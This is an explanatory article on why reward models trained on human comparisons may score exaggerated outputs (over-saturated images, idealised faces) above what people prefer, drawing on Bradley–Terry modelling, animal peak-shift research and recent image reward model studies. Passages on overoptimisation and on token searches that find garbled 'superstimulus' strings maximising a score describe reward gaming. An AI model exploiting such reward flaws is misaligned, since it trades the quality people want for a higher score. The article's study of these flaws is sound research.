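# Reward models that favour exaggerated outputs, and how to test for it

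## What is a reward model, and when is its favourite output an exaggeration?

A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to give an output a single score. The output can be anything a generator (a text or image model) produces, such as a picture or an answer to a question. Developers build reward models to judge qualities that a program can't check against an answer key, such as whether one poem about a goldfish is better than another. Reward models are also practical because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback.

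A reward model's score is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Some reward models seem to give their highest scores to exaggerated versions of what people like, such as faces more ideal than real ones or answers padded to look thorough. Telling whether a high-scoring output is exaggerated starts with understanding how the model produces its score.

### From comparisons to a score

People first choose between outputs that a generator made for the same prompt. Their instructions vary by dataset. Pick-a-Pic, an image dataset, shows users two pictures and asks them to click the one they personally prefer. The HPD datasets ask people to rank four pictures on a mixture of aesthetic appeal, match with the text and image quality. ImageRewardDB also asks for a ranking of four, but by match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces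 Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, compared these instructions because they suspected that the wording affects what raters pick.

Raters comparing two text answers often mark how much better one is than the other. Researchers at Anthropic gave raters an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, when training early versions of Claude. According to Lambert, almost all developers then reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so a strong preference gets the same label as a slight one.

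To turn the labels into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It takes the chance that a person prefers output A to output B to be the logistic function of the difference of their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model scores a photograph 1.6 and a copy with somewhat stronger colours 2.1, the difference is 0.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. The model therefore predicts that about 62% of people will choose the more colourful copy. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

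Fitting the model means adjusting the network's weights so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.47 if the person chose the colourful copy and 0.97 if they chose the original. The procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty and moves on to more pairs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes from a public leaderboard.

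The formula assumes that preferences are consistent. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, it predicts that 69% prefer A to C. But Lambert notes that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the choice is complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The score also combines helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste into one number, so it can rise for many reasons, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

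### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is to select outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from the generator and keeps the one that scores highest. Developers also filter training data by score (Xu, 2026, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*).

Training against the score goes further by changing the generator's weights. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts them so that outputs score higher on average, usually with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original. Overoptimisation occurs when the developer pushes the score so high that the quality it is meant to measure falls.

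Researchers also use reward models to rank whole systems, by averaging the scores of many outputs. Leaderboards such as LMArena instead collect visitors' votes on pairs of outputs and convert them into Elo ratings, a method from chess. Most of the open-weight image generators on LMArena have already had some training on human preferences, according to Mannering and colleagues. The same kind of judgement is thus often used to train a generator and later to grade it, so a bias in that judgement would go unnoticed in the grade.

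### Two curves over one attribute

Colour saturation, the intensity of the colours in a picture, is an attribute, meaning a nameable property that an output can have in different amounts. It is a convenient test case because software can change it while the scene stays the same. We could edit a holiday photograph into a series of versions, from nearly grey to garish, and plot two curves across them, one for how much people like each version and one for the score the reward model gives it.

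Several studies have measured how people's ratings of an image change with its colour saturation. In *Naturalness and Image Quality*, de Ridder (1996) had people judge natural images at different levels of saturation. Perceived colourfulness rose steadily with saturation, while judged quality and naturalness rose and then fell. In *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues multiplied the colour intensity of every pixel in two scenes by factors between 0.4 and 1.8 and asked twenty people to rate the results. Quality ratings peaked at 1.2 and naturalness ratings at 1.0, the unaltered image, and both dropped at 1.8. The gap between the two peaks was small, and for ordinary flat images it was not statistically significant, though de Ridder had found a difference in the same direction. *Aesthetic Evaluation of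 Digitally Reproduced Art Images* similarly summarises the wider literature as showing that Western adults prefer more saturated colours, provided they are not "too vivid".

The preferred level is the amount that human judges like best in a given context, here about 1.2. It can differ from the natural level and may vary with the subject of the picture. One possible reading of the results in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* is that the preferred level is higher for pleasant scenes than for unpleasant ones.

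An output is exaggerated when it has more of a liked attribute than people prefer. A reward model favours exaggeration when its score keeps rising past the preferred level. In symbols, r(a) > r(p) for some a > p, where a is the amount of the attribute, p is the preferred level, and everything else about the output stays fixed. Suppose a garish version at a = 1.8 scores 0.5 more than the version at a = 1.2. The reward model then predicts that 62% of people would pick the garish version. This can be tested by asking people to choose between the two, and the prediction is wrong if most pick the other version.

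Some evidence suggests that real scores behave like this for saturation. *Guidance Matters* (2026) changed the saturation of 20 photographs from a standard collection and scored every version with two image reward models, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Each model's score rose significantly with saturation in 14 of the 20 photographs. But a rise in score from grey to natural saturation could produce much the same correlation, and the test included no human ratings of the same versions.

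Reward models also differ in what they favour. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) examined sampled pictures and found that HPSv2 tends to give higher scores to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, whereas PickScore, another image reward model, tends to favour dim light and muted colours. For some attributes, the score peaks and then falls as the attribute increases. When Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real face photographs in small steps, PickScore's scores fell in both directions from the unaltered picture.

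It helps to separate three claims. The weakest is that a reward model's score rises with saturation. A stronger claim is that the score keeps rising beyond the level people like best, which requires measuring both the score and human preference across saturation levels for the same pictures. The third is that this rise changes what trained generators produce, which requires evidence from the generators. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports one example from training against HPSv2, where the score kept climbing while the pictures collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160.

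### High scores with other causes

A rising score can also come from a cue that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the better photographs in the training pairs often happened to have a thin white border. A reward model could learn to give higher scores to photographs with a border. People never cared about the border, so there is no preferred level to overshoot.

Text reward models have a related fault. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten of these models to score every token in their vocabularies (a token is a word or a piece of one) as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones, partly because pleasant words are common. After controlling for emotional tone, the researchers still found the pattern in two of the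 ten models for the "best" thing ever, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". They suspect that the reward models inherited it from the language models they were built on. Some terms for minority groups also scored very low. This more likely comes from the comparison data, where such terms probably appear disproportionately in the answers that raters reject.

Saturation might be a cue of this sort. *Guidance Matters* describes how raising an image generator's guidance scale makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but over-saturates them at high values. If raters chose such pictures for following the prompt, a reward model could learn to reward the saturated colours. Xu also found that PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred versions of the face photographs. This result is ambiguous because blur can seem a fault but also smooths the skin. Only human ratings could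 settle whether people like any of this blur.

Other inputs score high but look like noise to people. Christian and colleagues ran a search that swaps tokens step by step to push a score as high as possible. For the "greatest thing" question, the best single token for one small reward model was "LOVE", which scored 4.6, but the search found that two asterisks followed by "LIFE." scored 9.4. Searches for longer answers ended in phrases such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The researchers call these strings "superstimuli", by analogy with images that others have built to study computer-vision networks. But a garbled string isn't really an exaggeration of something people like. In the photograph example, the equivalent would be a pattern of specks that raises the score but looks to the viewer like dirt on the same scene.

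A reward model's strong preference is not an exaggeration if people share it just as strongly. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Of the two real photographs in a set, participants tended to rank higher the one they also rated as more attractive. They did so even when asked to judge fidelity, though less strongly than when asked to judge by aesthetic preference. A reward model that copies this taste predicts people's judgements correctly, because its score rises with attractiveness in step with human liking. One can still object that the participants did not answer the question they were given, but that objection concerns their judgement, not whether the model exaggerates it.

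### Supernormal stimuli in animals and people

Biologists described a similar pattern in animals long before anyone built a reward model. A supernormal stimulus, a term coined by Niko Tinbergen, is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one it exaggerates. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen found that they responded more strongly to a red knitting needle with three white bands than to an accurate three-dimensional model of the parent's head and bill. Small songbirds that lay pale blue, grey-dappled eggs preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off. Male sticklebacks attacked wooden floats with red undersides, and if the red was strong enough, they attacked the floats more fiercely than they did real rivals.

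*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* explains that animals recognise important objects by a few key stimuli. A more intense key stimulus can strengthen the response, and an object that combines several of them may provoke a stronger response than almost anything in nature. Writers on AI alignment have adopted the idea under the name "superstimulus". Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the ancestral environment and so lies outside the "training dataset" of human taste.

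The comparison with reward models holds for the shape of the response, in that a response formed on one range of examples is even stronger for an object beyond that range. The two may or may not have the same cause, and they are errors by different standards. A songbird sitting on a dummy egg is making an error because the behaviour does nothing for its offspring, whereas a reward model is in error when it fails to predict what people would choose. People like the holiday photograph best at 1.2 times its natural colour, so a high score there is correct, and only colour beyond 1.2 counts as exaggeration.

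Even in animals, a rising preference curve does not prove a preference for exaggeration. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* offered artificial snail shells to a fish that lives in such shells. The most common pattern was a preference that kept rising up to the most extreme replicas, three standard deviations above the population mean. Shells that extreme are still plausible in nature, and the study leaves a formal test of supernormal preference to future work with more extreme shells.

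There is little evidence that people prefer supernormal stimuli. Hari (2023) states in a poster abstract, *Task Switching Differentially Perturbs Neural Geometry*, that nobody has yet conclusively established that humans choose them. Hari also discusses peak shift, a proposed explanation in which the strongest response lies beyond the most valued object, in the direction away from the poor ones. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* lists make-up, slightly enlarged eyes and averaged faces as familiar human examples, all of which make faces more attractive. These examples show that people can like a departure from the typical, but not that liking keeps rising as the departure grows. The enlargement of the eyes, for instance, is only slight.

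Stronger exaggeration has given a different result. *Beautification of images by generative adversarial networks* used a neural network to make pictures more beautiful by adjustable amounts. The effect on viewers weakened at high strengths, contrary to what a peak-shift theory of art would predict. The saturation ratings follow a similar pattern, with a peak just above the natural level and a drop at 1.8. So far, there is little evidence that reward models merely inherit a taste for exaggeration from their raters.

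## Why would training on human comparisons lead a model to reward too much of a good feature?

If people stop liking an attribute past a certain level, a reward model trained on their choices should learn to stop rewarding it past that level. At least four things could prevent this. The training comparisons may include no outputs past the preferred level. Learning to tell good outputs from bad ones may shift the highest score to outputs more extreme than the good ones, as it does in animals. Choosing the top-scoring outputs may select those the reward model has mistakenly scored too high. People's choices may also favour the more striking option because of how they see the two options. Several of these can happen at once, but they lead to different predictions.

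### Missing examples

Let z be the amount of detail in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose people's liking for a picture is −(z − 6)². Liking is highest at z = 6 and falls equally on both sides. Suppose also that the generator behind the training pictures produced no picture above z = 5. In every training pair, the picture with more detail is then closer to 6, so a consistent rater always picks it, and the choices contain no evidence that a picture can have too much detail.

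The simplest reward model for these data is a straight line, r(z) = wz. With any positive weight w, the model ranks every training pair correctly. It also ranks z = 10 first, although people like that picture only as much as one with z = 2 (both have a liking of −16).

The Bradley–Terry model has no finite best weight w here. If the winner of a pair has d more units of detail than the loser, the penalty for that pair is ln(1 + e^(−wd)). For d = 1, the penalty is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.13 at w = 2 and 0.007 at w = 5, and it never reaches zero. Since d is positive in every pair, raising w lowers every penalty, so training would go on raising it forever. In practice, developers stop after a set number of steps or add a penalty on large weights. The steepness of the score then depends on those decisions and is a poor measure of how strongly people feel.

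Real raters disagree with each other and with themselves, which gives w a finite best value. Suppose that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with one tenth of their liking as the score. For pictures one unit apart, they choose as follows:

| Pair | Share choosing the more detailed picture |
|---|---|
| z = 1 or z = 0 | 75% |
| z = 2 or z = 1 | 71% |
| z = 3 or z = 2 | 67% |
| z = 4 or z = 3 | 62% |
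| z = 5 or z = 4 | 57% |

If each pair appears equally often, the best weight for the straight line is about 0.69. This reward model predicts that 94% of people would choose the picture at z = 10 over the one at z = 6, but only 17% would.

The table does contain a warning, because the more detailed picture's lead shrinks with every step. A nonlinear score could capture this trend, and a quadratic one would find the peak at exactly 6, given enough data. But many other curves fit the range from 0 to 5 just as well and give different predictions above it. The trend is also hard to see in small samples, because with 100 choices per pair, chance alone typically moves each percentage by about five points, as much as the difference between neighbouring rows.

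On this explanation, the score goes wrong near the edge of the training data, wherever that edge is. Adding comparisons in which overdone pictures lose should fix this if the reward model can represent a peak. A linear model can't, and its best weight would still be positive even with pairs covering the whole range from 0 to 10, because liking rises on more of the steps than it falls.

How often training sets lack overdone outputs has to be measured. It seems doubtful that they lack over-saturated images, since image generators over-saturate when developers set the guidance scale high, and some of those images probably end up in the comparisons. A lack of overdone outputs is more plausible for attributes that the generators of the time could not yet overdo. In that case, a dataset built from the outputs of weak generators would be a poor guide to the outputs of stronger ones.

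### What networks do far from their training data

Reward models are neural networks, and a straight line may be a bad approximation of their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For an image classifier, that means assigning each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

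The researchers trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on changed versions, such as sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small separate network to tell it apart from the training data. The small network's score ranged from 0.5, when it could not tell the two apart, to 1, when it always could. The higher this score, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant. The pattern held for three kinds of training penalty and for convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

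Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the layers. During training, a layer's weights come to respond mainly to the directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lines up less well with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the offsets that each layer adds regardless of the input, and in a trained network these add up to something close to the best constant answer.

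One of their tasks resembles reward modelling. The network predicted the reward for each action, which was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming a class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift towards this constant on unfamiliar inputs will therefore abstain, because the predicted reward for abstaining is 0. The researchers used this effect to make networks more cautious.

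A reward model that behaved like this would level off beyond its training data. It would give two wildly overdone pictures nearly equal scores, so its predicted preference between them would approach 50%. Its scores would not keep rising endlessly like the straight line, though they could still overshoot.

The finding may not carry over to reward models, however. Kang and colleagues did not train any of these networks on pairs with a Bradley–Terry penalty, and under that penalty no constant score is better than any other. A reward model that gives every output the same score predicts 50% for every pair, so its penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever that score is. Training therefore does not determine where the score levels off, and it could level off above the scores of the pictures people like best.

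An overdone picture may also be closer than a sketch to the training data of a network trained on photographs. A holiday photograph at 1.8 times its natural saturation, for example, still shows the same beach. The score could therefore keep rising through the range that matters to users and flatten only at levels of exaggeration that no generator produces.

Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead a network. Developers who select outputs by their reward model score, or train a generator to raise that score, are also searching for inputs that push a network's output in one direction. The token search by Christian and colleagues did the same. Outputs found this way may resemble the exceptions more than the rule.

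### Peak shift

If reward models are subject to peak shift, an effect known from animal psychology, they could overshoot even when their training data cover the preferred level well. An animal that learns to respond to one stimulus and ignore a similar one often responds most strongly to a third, which lies a little beyond the rewarded stimulus, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe peak shift as a consistent finding in most laboratory animals.

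The classic experiments began in 1956, when Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. When tested on eleven wavelengths from 490 to 610, the birds pecked most at 550 and less on either side, in a roughly bell-shaped curve. In 1959, Hanson repeated the procedure with a second light that brought no reward, set at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres for four different groups. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* recounts that all four groups now pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550, and that the shift was larger the closer the unrewarded light had been to 550.

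Kenneth Spence published a theory in 1937 that accounts for this pattern, and his student Kuenne (1946) describes it in *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior*. In this theory, when an animal is rewarded for choosing one stimulus and not another, it develops a tendency to approach the first and an inhibition against approaching the second. Both extend to similar stimuli, and weaken as the stimuli become less similar. The animal's response to any stimulus depends on the strength of the approach tendency minus the strength of the inhibition.

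Suppose the approach tendency is a bell curve (a Gaussian) of height 1 centred on the rewarded stimulus at z = 0, and the inhibition is a bell curve of half that height centred on the unrewarded one at z = −1. Both have a width, or standard deviation, of 1. The response is then

f(z) = e^(−z²/2) − ½ e^(−(z+1)²/2)

At the rewarded stimulus, f(0) = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The response peaks slightly to the right, at f(0.29) = 0.96 − 0.22 = 0.74, because the inhibition has dropped more than the approach tendency. Further right, the approach tendency drops substantially too, and the response falls to 0.54 at z = 1 and 0.01 at z = 3.

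If we move the unrewarded stimulus to −2, the peak shifts by only 0.11, in line with Hanson's result that distant unrewarded lights had less effect. The peak can't move a full width beyond the rewarded stimulus, even if the inhibition is as strong as the approach tendency.

Spence's theory thus predicts that the effects of training fade as the test sizes get further from the training sizes. In Kuenne's example, an animal that has learned to choose a square of 160 square centimetres over one of 100 should also choose 256 over 160 and 100 over 62, but should not consistently choose the larger square in pairs much further from the training sizes. In the experiments she reviews, rats and chimpanzees mostly behaved this way. They chose the relative size that had earned a reward much more often than chance when the test pair was one step from the training pair, but their choices fell towards chance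 as the distance increased to five steps.

In a reward model, the chosen outputs would correspond to the rewarded stimulus and the rejected outputs to the unrewarded one. If most rejected pictures have too little detail, the score should peak at slightly more detail than the typical chosen picture has, and then fall. This differs from the straight line, which has no peak. A reward model could therefore favour too much detail even when the chosen pictures have exactly the amount people prefer.

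Rejected outputs on both sides should cancel the shift. If we add a second inhibition curve of half height at z = +1, the peak in the example returns to 0. *When time matters* used such a design with people and predicted no peak shift for this reason, citing an earlier experiment by Ng and colleagues that found none. A developer could likewise balance the comparisons so that pictures lose for having too much detail about as often as for having too little.

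Some results with people do not fit Spence's theory. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* had 24 students watch a blue square appear for different lengths of time. The students learned to press a button for one duration, the target, and to reject another, and then judged eleven durations without feedback. When the target was the eighth duration and the rejected one was the tenth, their responses centred on 6.75, shifted away from the rejected duration as Spence would predict. When the target was the tenth and the rejected one was the eighth, their responses centred on 9.09, shifted *towards* the rejected duration.

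Adaptation-level theory explains both results by supposing that people judge a stimulus against the average of everything they have seen so far. In training, that average was 9. Most of the test durations were shorter, so the average dropped to about 7, and the students' idea of the target dropped with it. The theory predicted centres of 5.98 and 7.98, which were shifted in the right directions but too far. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the test had only one duration longer than the tenth, so stray responses could do little except lower the centre. But the paper also cites an earlier timing experiment by Bizo and McMahon in which the peak itself fell between the target and the rejected duration.

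Only one side of this dispute could apply to reward models. A reward model's weights stay fixed while it scores, and its score for one picture doesn't depend on the pictures it scored before, so it has no running average to adapt. If adaptation is the main cause of peak shift in people, the human results give no reason to expect peak shift in a reward model, and the analogy has to rest on Spence's mechanism alone.

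### When the response keeps rising

Spence's bell curves are an assumption, and a network may not produce anything like them. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, start from the sense organs instead. They describe a stimulus as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell. To measure how strongly two stimuli overlap, they multiply the activities cell by cell and add up the results, an operation that mathematicians call a dot product. The response to a new stimulus s then depends on its overlap with the rewarded stimulus s⁺ minus its overlap with the unrewarded stimulus s⁻:

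d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

Suppose a sense organ has two cells, whose activity is s⁻ = (0.4, 0.5) for an unrewarded stimulus and s⁺ = (0.6, 0.5) for a rewarded one. The second cell is equally active for both, so the response d(s) is 0.2 times the activity of the first. It is 0.08 for the unrewarded stimulus, 0.12 for the rewarded one and 0.18 for a stronger stimulus at (0.9, 0.5). Along the straight line from s⁻ through s⁺, the response keeps rising until the first cell reaches its maximum activity.

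Experiments on loudness come close to this prediction. In one cited by Ghirlanda and Enquist, rats learned to respond to a 78-decibel noise but not an 87-decibel one, or the reverse. In both cases, the response kept rising as the noise moved past the rewarded level, away from the unrewarded one. Gulls choosing between grey dummy eggs consistently preferred the lighter one but did not reliably prefer a white egg to darker ones, so the preference seems to have had a limit. Length had a similar effect in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, where rats trained with a 50-centimetre black panel responded more strongly to a 100-centimetre one.

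*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a later review by the same researchers, divides the evidence into two kinds. Changing a stimulus's wavelength shifts activity from some receptors to others and leaves the total about the same. With changes like this, the stimulus that draws the strongest response is close to a familiar one, and the response is not much stronger than the response to the familiar one. Changing the intensity raises or lowers total activity, and the response often keeps rising, so some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one. The review finds no difference in principle between peak shift and the response to supernormal stimuli.

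The overlap formula also describes what the first step of training does to a simple reward model. Suppose that the model represents each output as a list of features x, and its score is the dot product w·x, with all the weights in w starting at zero. The Bradley–Terry penalty for one pair is ln(1 + e^(−w·(x⁺ − x⁻))), where x⁺ is the chosen output and x⁻ the rejected one. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, which here gives

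w = (η/2)(x⁺ − x⁻)

where η is the size of the training step. The score of a new output s is therefore (η/2)(s·x⁺ − s·x⁻), which is Ghirlanda and Enquist's d(s) times a constant.

Peak shift and missing examples are thus more alike than they first appear. The same training on a good and a bad example can give a small overshoot or a long rise, depending on whether the attribute changes which features are active or how active they are. Length and amount of detail might behave like loudness, since a longer answer has more of almost everything, and hue might behave like wavelength. But a large network computes its own features, and doubling the detail in a picture may not double anything inside the network. Measuring how those features change as detail increases would be a more direct test than reasoning from experiments on pigeons.

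People can also generalise by following a rule. Kuenne proposed that a child who has learned to think "always the smaller one" will apply this to squares of any size, whereas a child without the words will behave more like an animal and respond by similarity to the training squares. Livesey and McLaren likewise explain their results with adults as a shift from responding by physical similarity to following a rule that people can put into words. A reward model that had learned something equivalent to "more detail is better" would, like the child with the rule, apply it well outside the range of its training examples.

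### Selecting outputs also selects errors

Even an unbiased reward model makes errors, and keeping the highest-scoring outputs favours those it happened to overrate. Suppose that the score is the sum of an output's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. An output that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, because quality and error each account for half of the score on average. More generally, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If the error had only a quarter of the variance of quality, a score of 4 would mean an expected quality of 3.2.

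In best-of-n sampling with both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average score of about 2.5 and an average quality of about 1.25. With 1,000 outputs, those averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The score improves twice as much as the quality, but drawing more outputs continues to improve both.

None of this makes the selected outputs exaggerated. If the error is unrelated to the amount of detail, an overdone picture is no more likely to get a lucky score than an underdone one. In a simple example, a generator produces equal numbers of pictures at z = 5, 6 and 7, which people value at −1, 0 and −1, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.5 at all three levels. Among the pictures that score above 5, those at z = 5 and z = 7 are equally common, and those at z = 6 are about 14 times as common as either.

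The result changes if the error grows with the attribute. Suppose the error's standard deviation is 1 at z = 5, 1.5 at z = 6 and 2 at z = 7. Its average is still zero at every level, so the reward model does not favour detail on average. With a threshold of 2, 9.1% of the best-liked pictures (z = 6) pass, compared with 6.7% of the overdone ones (z = 7). With a threshold of 5, the overdone pictures pass about three times as often as the best-liked ones. The overshoot therefore comes from selecting pictures with high scores, and it increases as the threshold rises.

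Errors could well grow in this way, because a reward model has fewer comparisons to learn from near the edge of its training data. For example, if the training data leave the slope of a straight-line score uncertain by 0.1 per unit, the resulting error relative to the middle of the range, at z = 2.5, is 0.25 at z = 5 and 0.75 at z = 10. However, any one reward model has a single slope, so this error would raise the scores of all overdone pictures if the slope is too steep and lower them all if it is too shallow. Some reward models would therefore favour exaggeration and others would avoid it. The example with three levels of detail depends instead on scores scattering more widely among overdone pictures *within* one reward model. The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found is evidence against that, since it makes predictions for unfamiliar inputs more alike.

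This explanation is easy to distinguish from missing examples. If selection is responsible, the reward model should not generally favour detail in pictures that were not selected by score. A second reward model, trained on different comparisons, should also give the selected pictures lower scores than the first did, because its errors would be different. If the training data instead did not extend to overdone pictures, two reward models trained on similar data would probably both overrate them.

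### The choices may already favour the striking option

The remaining possibility is that the reward model has learned correctly from biased choices. Raters often see two outputs side by side and decide quickly. A person looking at one photograph may not notice how strong its colours are. The difference is obvious beside a duller copy and can settle the choice, even if the person would tire of the stronger colours with the photograph hanging at home.

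We can add such an effect to the earlier example. Let a person's considered liking again be −(z − 6)²/10, and suppose that in a quick comparison each unit of detail adds 0.4 to a picture's appeal because it catches the eye. The peak in appeal then moves from z = 6 to z = 8. On reflection, 40% of people would choose the picture at z = 8 over the one at z = 6, but in the quick comparison 60% do. A reward model that fits the quick choices perfectly gives its highest score at z = 8.

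Preference data commonly records only which output was "chosen" and which was "rejected", not how strongly the rater preferred it, and this can add to the bias. Suppose that three raters prefer the more vivid of two pictures by one point each, and a fourth prefers the other by four points. The less vivid picture leads by one point in total. But the labels show three wins to one for the vivid picture, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them scores it higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If vividness tends to please many people a little and annoy a few people a lot, the labels will overstate its appeal.

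More data of the same kind would not help in either case. More quick comparisons would show the same peak at 8, and new raters working under the same conditions would agree with the reward model. A developer who tested the model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset would find nothing wrong. The output it scores highest is exaggerated only if we define the preferred level by people's considered judgement rather than their quick choices.

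Some evidence suggests that human judgements depend on what else is in view or in memory. In the timing experiment, the students' responses centred below the target in both conditions, as one would expect if the many shorter durations in the test had pulled their judgement down. However, they were trying to recognise a duration, not saying which one they liked. Instructions also don't fully control the basis on which people choose. Mannering and colleagues found that participants who had to judge the fidelity of faces still favoured attractive ones. The saturation studies by de Ridder and by Kuijsters and colleagues collected ratings, not quick choices between pairs, so they can't show whether the two methods give different peaks. A direct test would have the same people judge the same pictures both ways and compare the two peaks.

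Seeing pictures side by side may not favour the stronger one. A garish picture can look wrong next to a natural-looking copy, even if people who saw it alone might have taken it for a sunny day. The comparison would then lower the saturation people choose, and a reward model trained on those choices would favour less saturation than people like when they see a picture by itself.

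## Do image reward models favour idealised pictures over realistic ones?

The most direct evidence concerns faces. Mannering and colleagues measured how attractiveness affects human raters, reward models and the pictures that generators produce, so their results are also relevant to where a preference for idealised faces comes from.

### Raters and attractive faces

In the user study, each of the 47 participants ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. Some were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality", the others by "aesthetic preference". Two faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a generator trained on that collection, but all four were presented as AI-generated.

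The main test used only the real photographs, because a generated face might rank low for its flaws rather than its looks. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over all the sets. If attractiveness had no influence, these averages would scatter around zero. They tended to be positive under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), and they were larger under the aesthetic one (p = 0.028). The higher-ranked photographs also tended to have higher trustworthiness ratings, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

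One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so putting a face first may have led some of them to rate it as more attractive.

To gauge how much the effect could matter, the researchers used the rankings to simulate matches between two generators on an Elo leaderboard. Both started with 1500 points. One entered the less attractive real photograph from each set (average attractiveness 34.1), and the other entered the more attractive generated face (average 67.9). Over 10,000 runs with the matches in random order, the generated faces finished on 1562 points and the photographs on 1438, a lead of about 124 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches.

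When the more attractive photographs (63.5) were matched against the less attractive generated faces (53.7), the photographs led by only 12 points. This is partly because the gap in attractiveness was much smaller than in the other simulation. But a straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. That estimate is rough, because the two simulations used different faces, but it suggests that raters gave the photographs little credit for being real, although software for detecting AI images could usually tell the two sources apart. Mannering and colleagues deliberately chose unevenly matched sets of faces. They present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards and don't claim to measure the distortion in any existing one.

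### Editing one attribute at a time

If raters favour attractive faces, reward models trained on their choices should favour them too. To test this, the researchers took 100 CelebA-HQ faces and edited them with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers and back. Shifting the numbers in a particular direction makes the face look, for example, younger or paler. They edited each face for 40 attributes at four random strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, where 0 leaves the face unchanged, producing 16,000 pictures.

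They then scored every picture with five reward models, using the caption "a photo of a face", and calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score. The five were PickScore, ImageReward, MPS, and two successors of HPSv2, called HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. As controls, the researchers added two models that they describe as not trained on human preferences. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text, and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor rates how good a picture looks.

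| Model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Strongest correlation of any edit |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | not among the top five | blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP (control) | not among the top five | heavy make-up (−0.33) |

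PickScore's scores also rose as edits made faces look younger (0.56) or more oval (0.55), and HPSv2.1's scores fell as edits made faces chubbier (−0.58).

CLIP is a more useful control than the LAION predictor, because PickScore and HPSv2.1 are versions of CLIP trained further on human comparisons. The strong link with attractiveness appears only after that training. The LAION predictor is harder to interpret. *Follow-Your-Preference* describes it as a predictor of human aesthetic preferences, so it probably reflects some human taste too.

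The caption could also have influenced the result, since these reward models score a picture together with its caption. The researchers repeated the test with an empty caption, with one constant caption, with a template that named the edited attribute, and with a description of each picture written by a language model. The language model's descriptions tended to weaken the correlation with attractiveness. They removed it for ImageReward, but for the other four reward models it persisted with every kind of caption.

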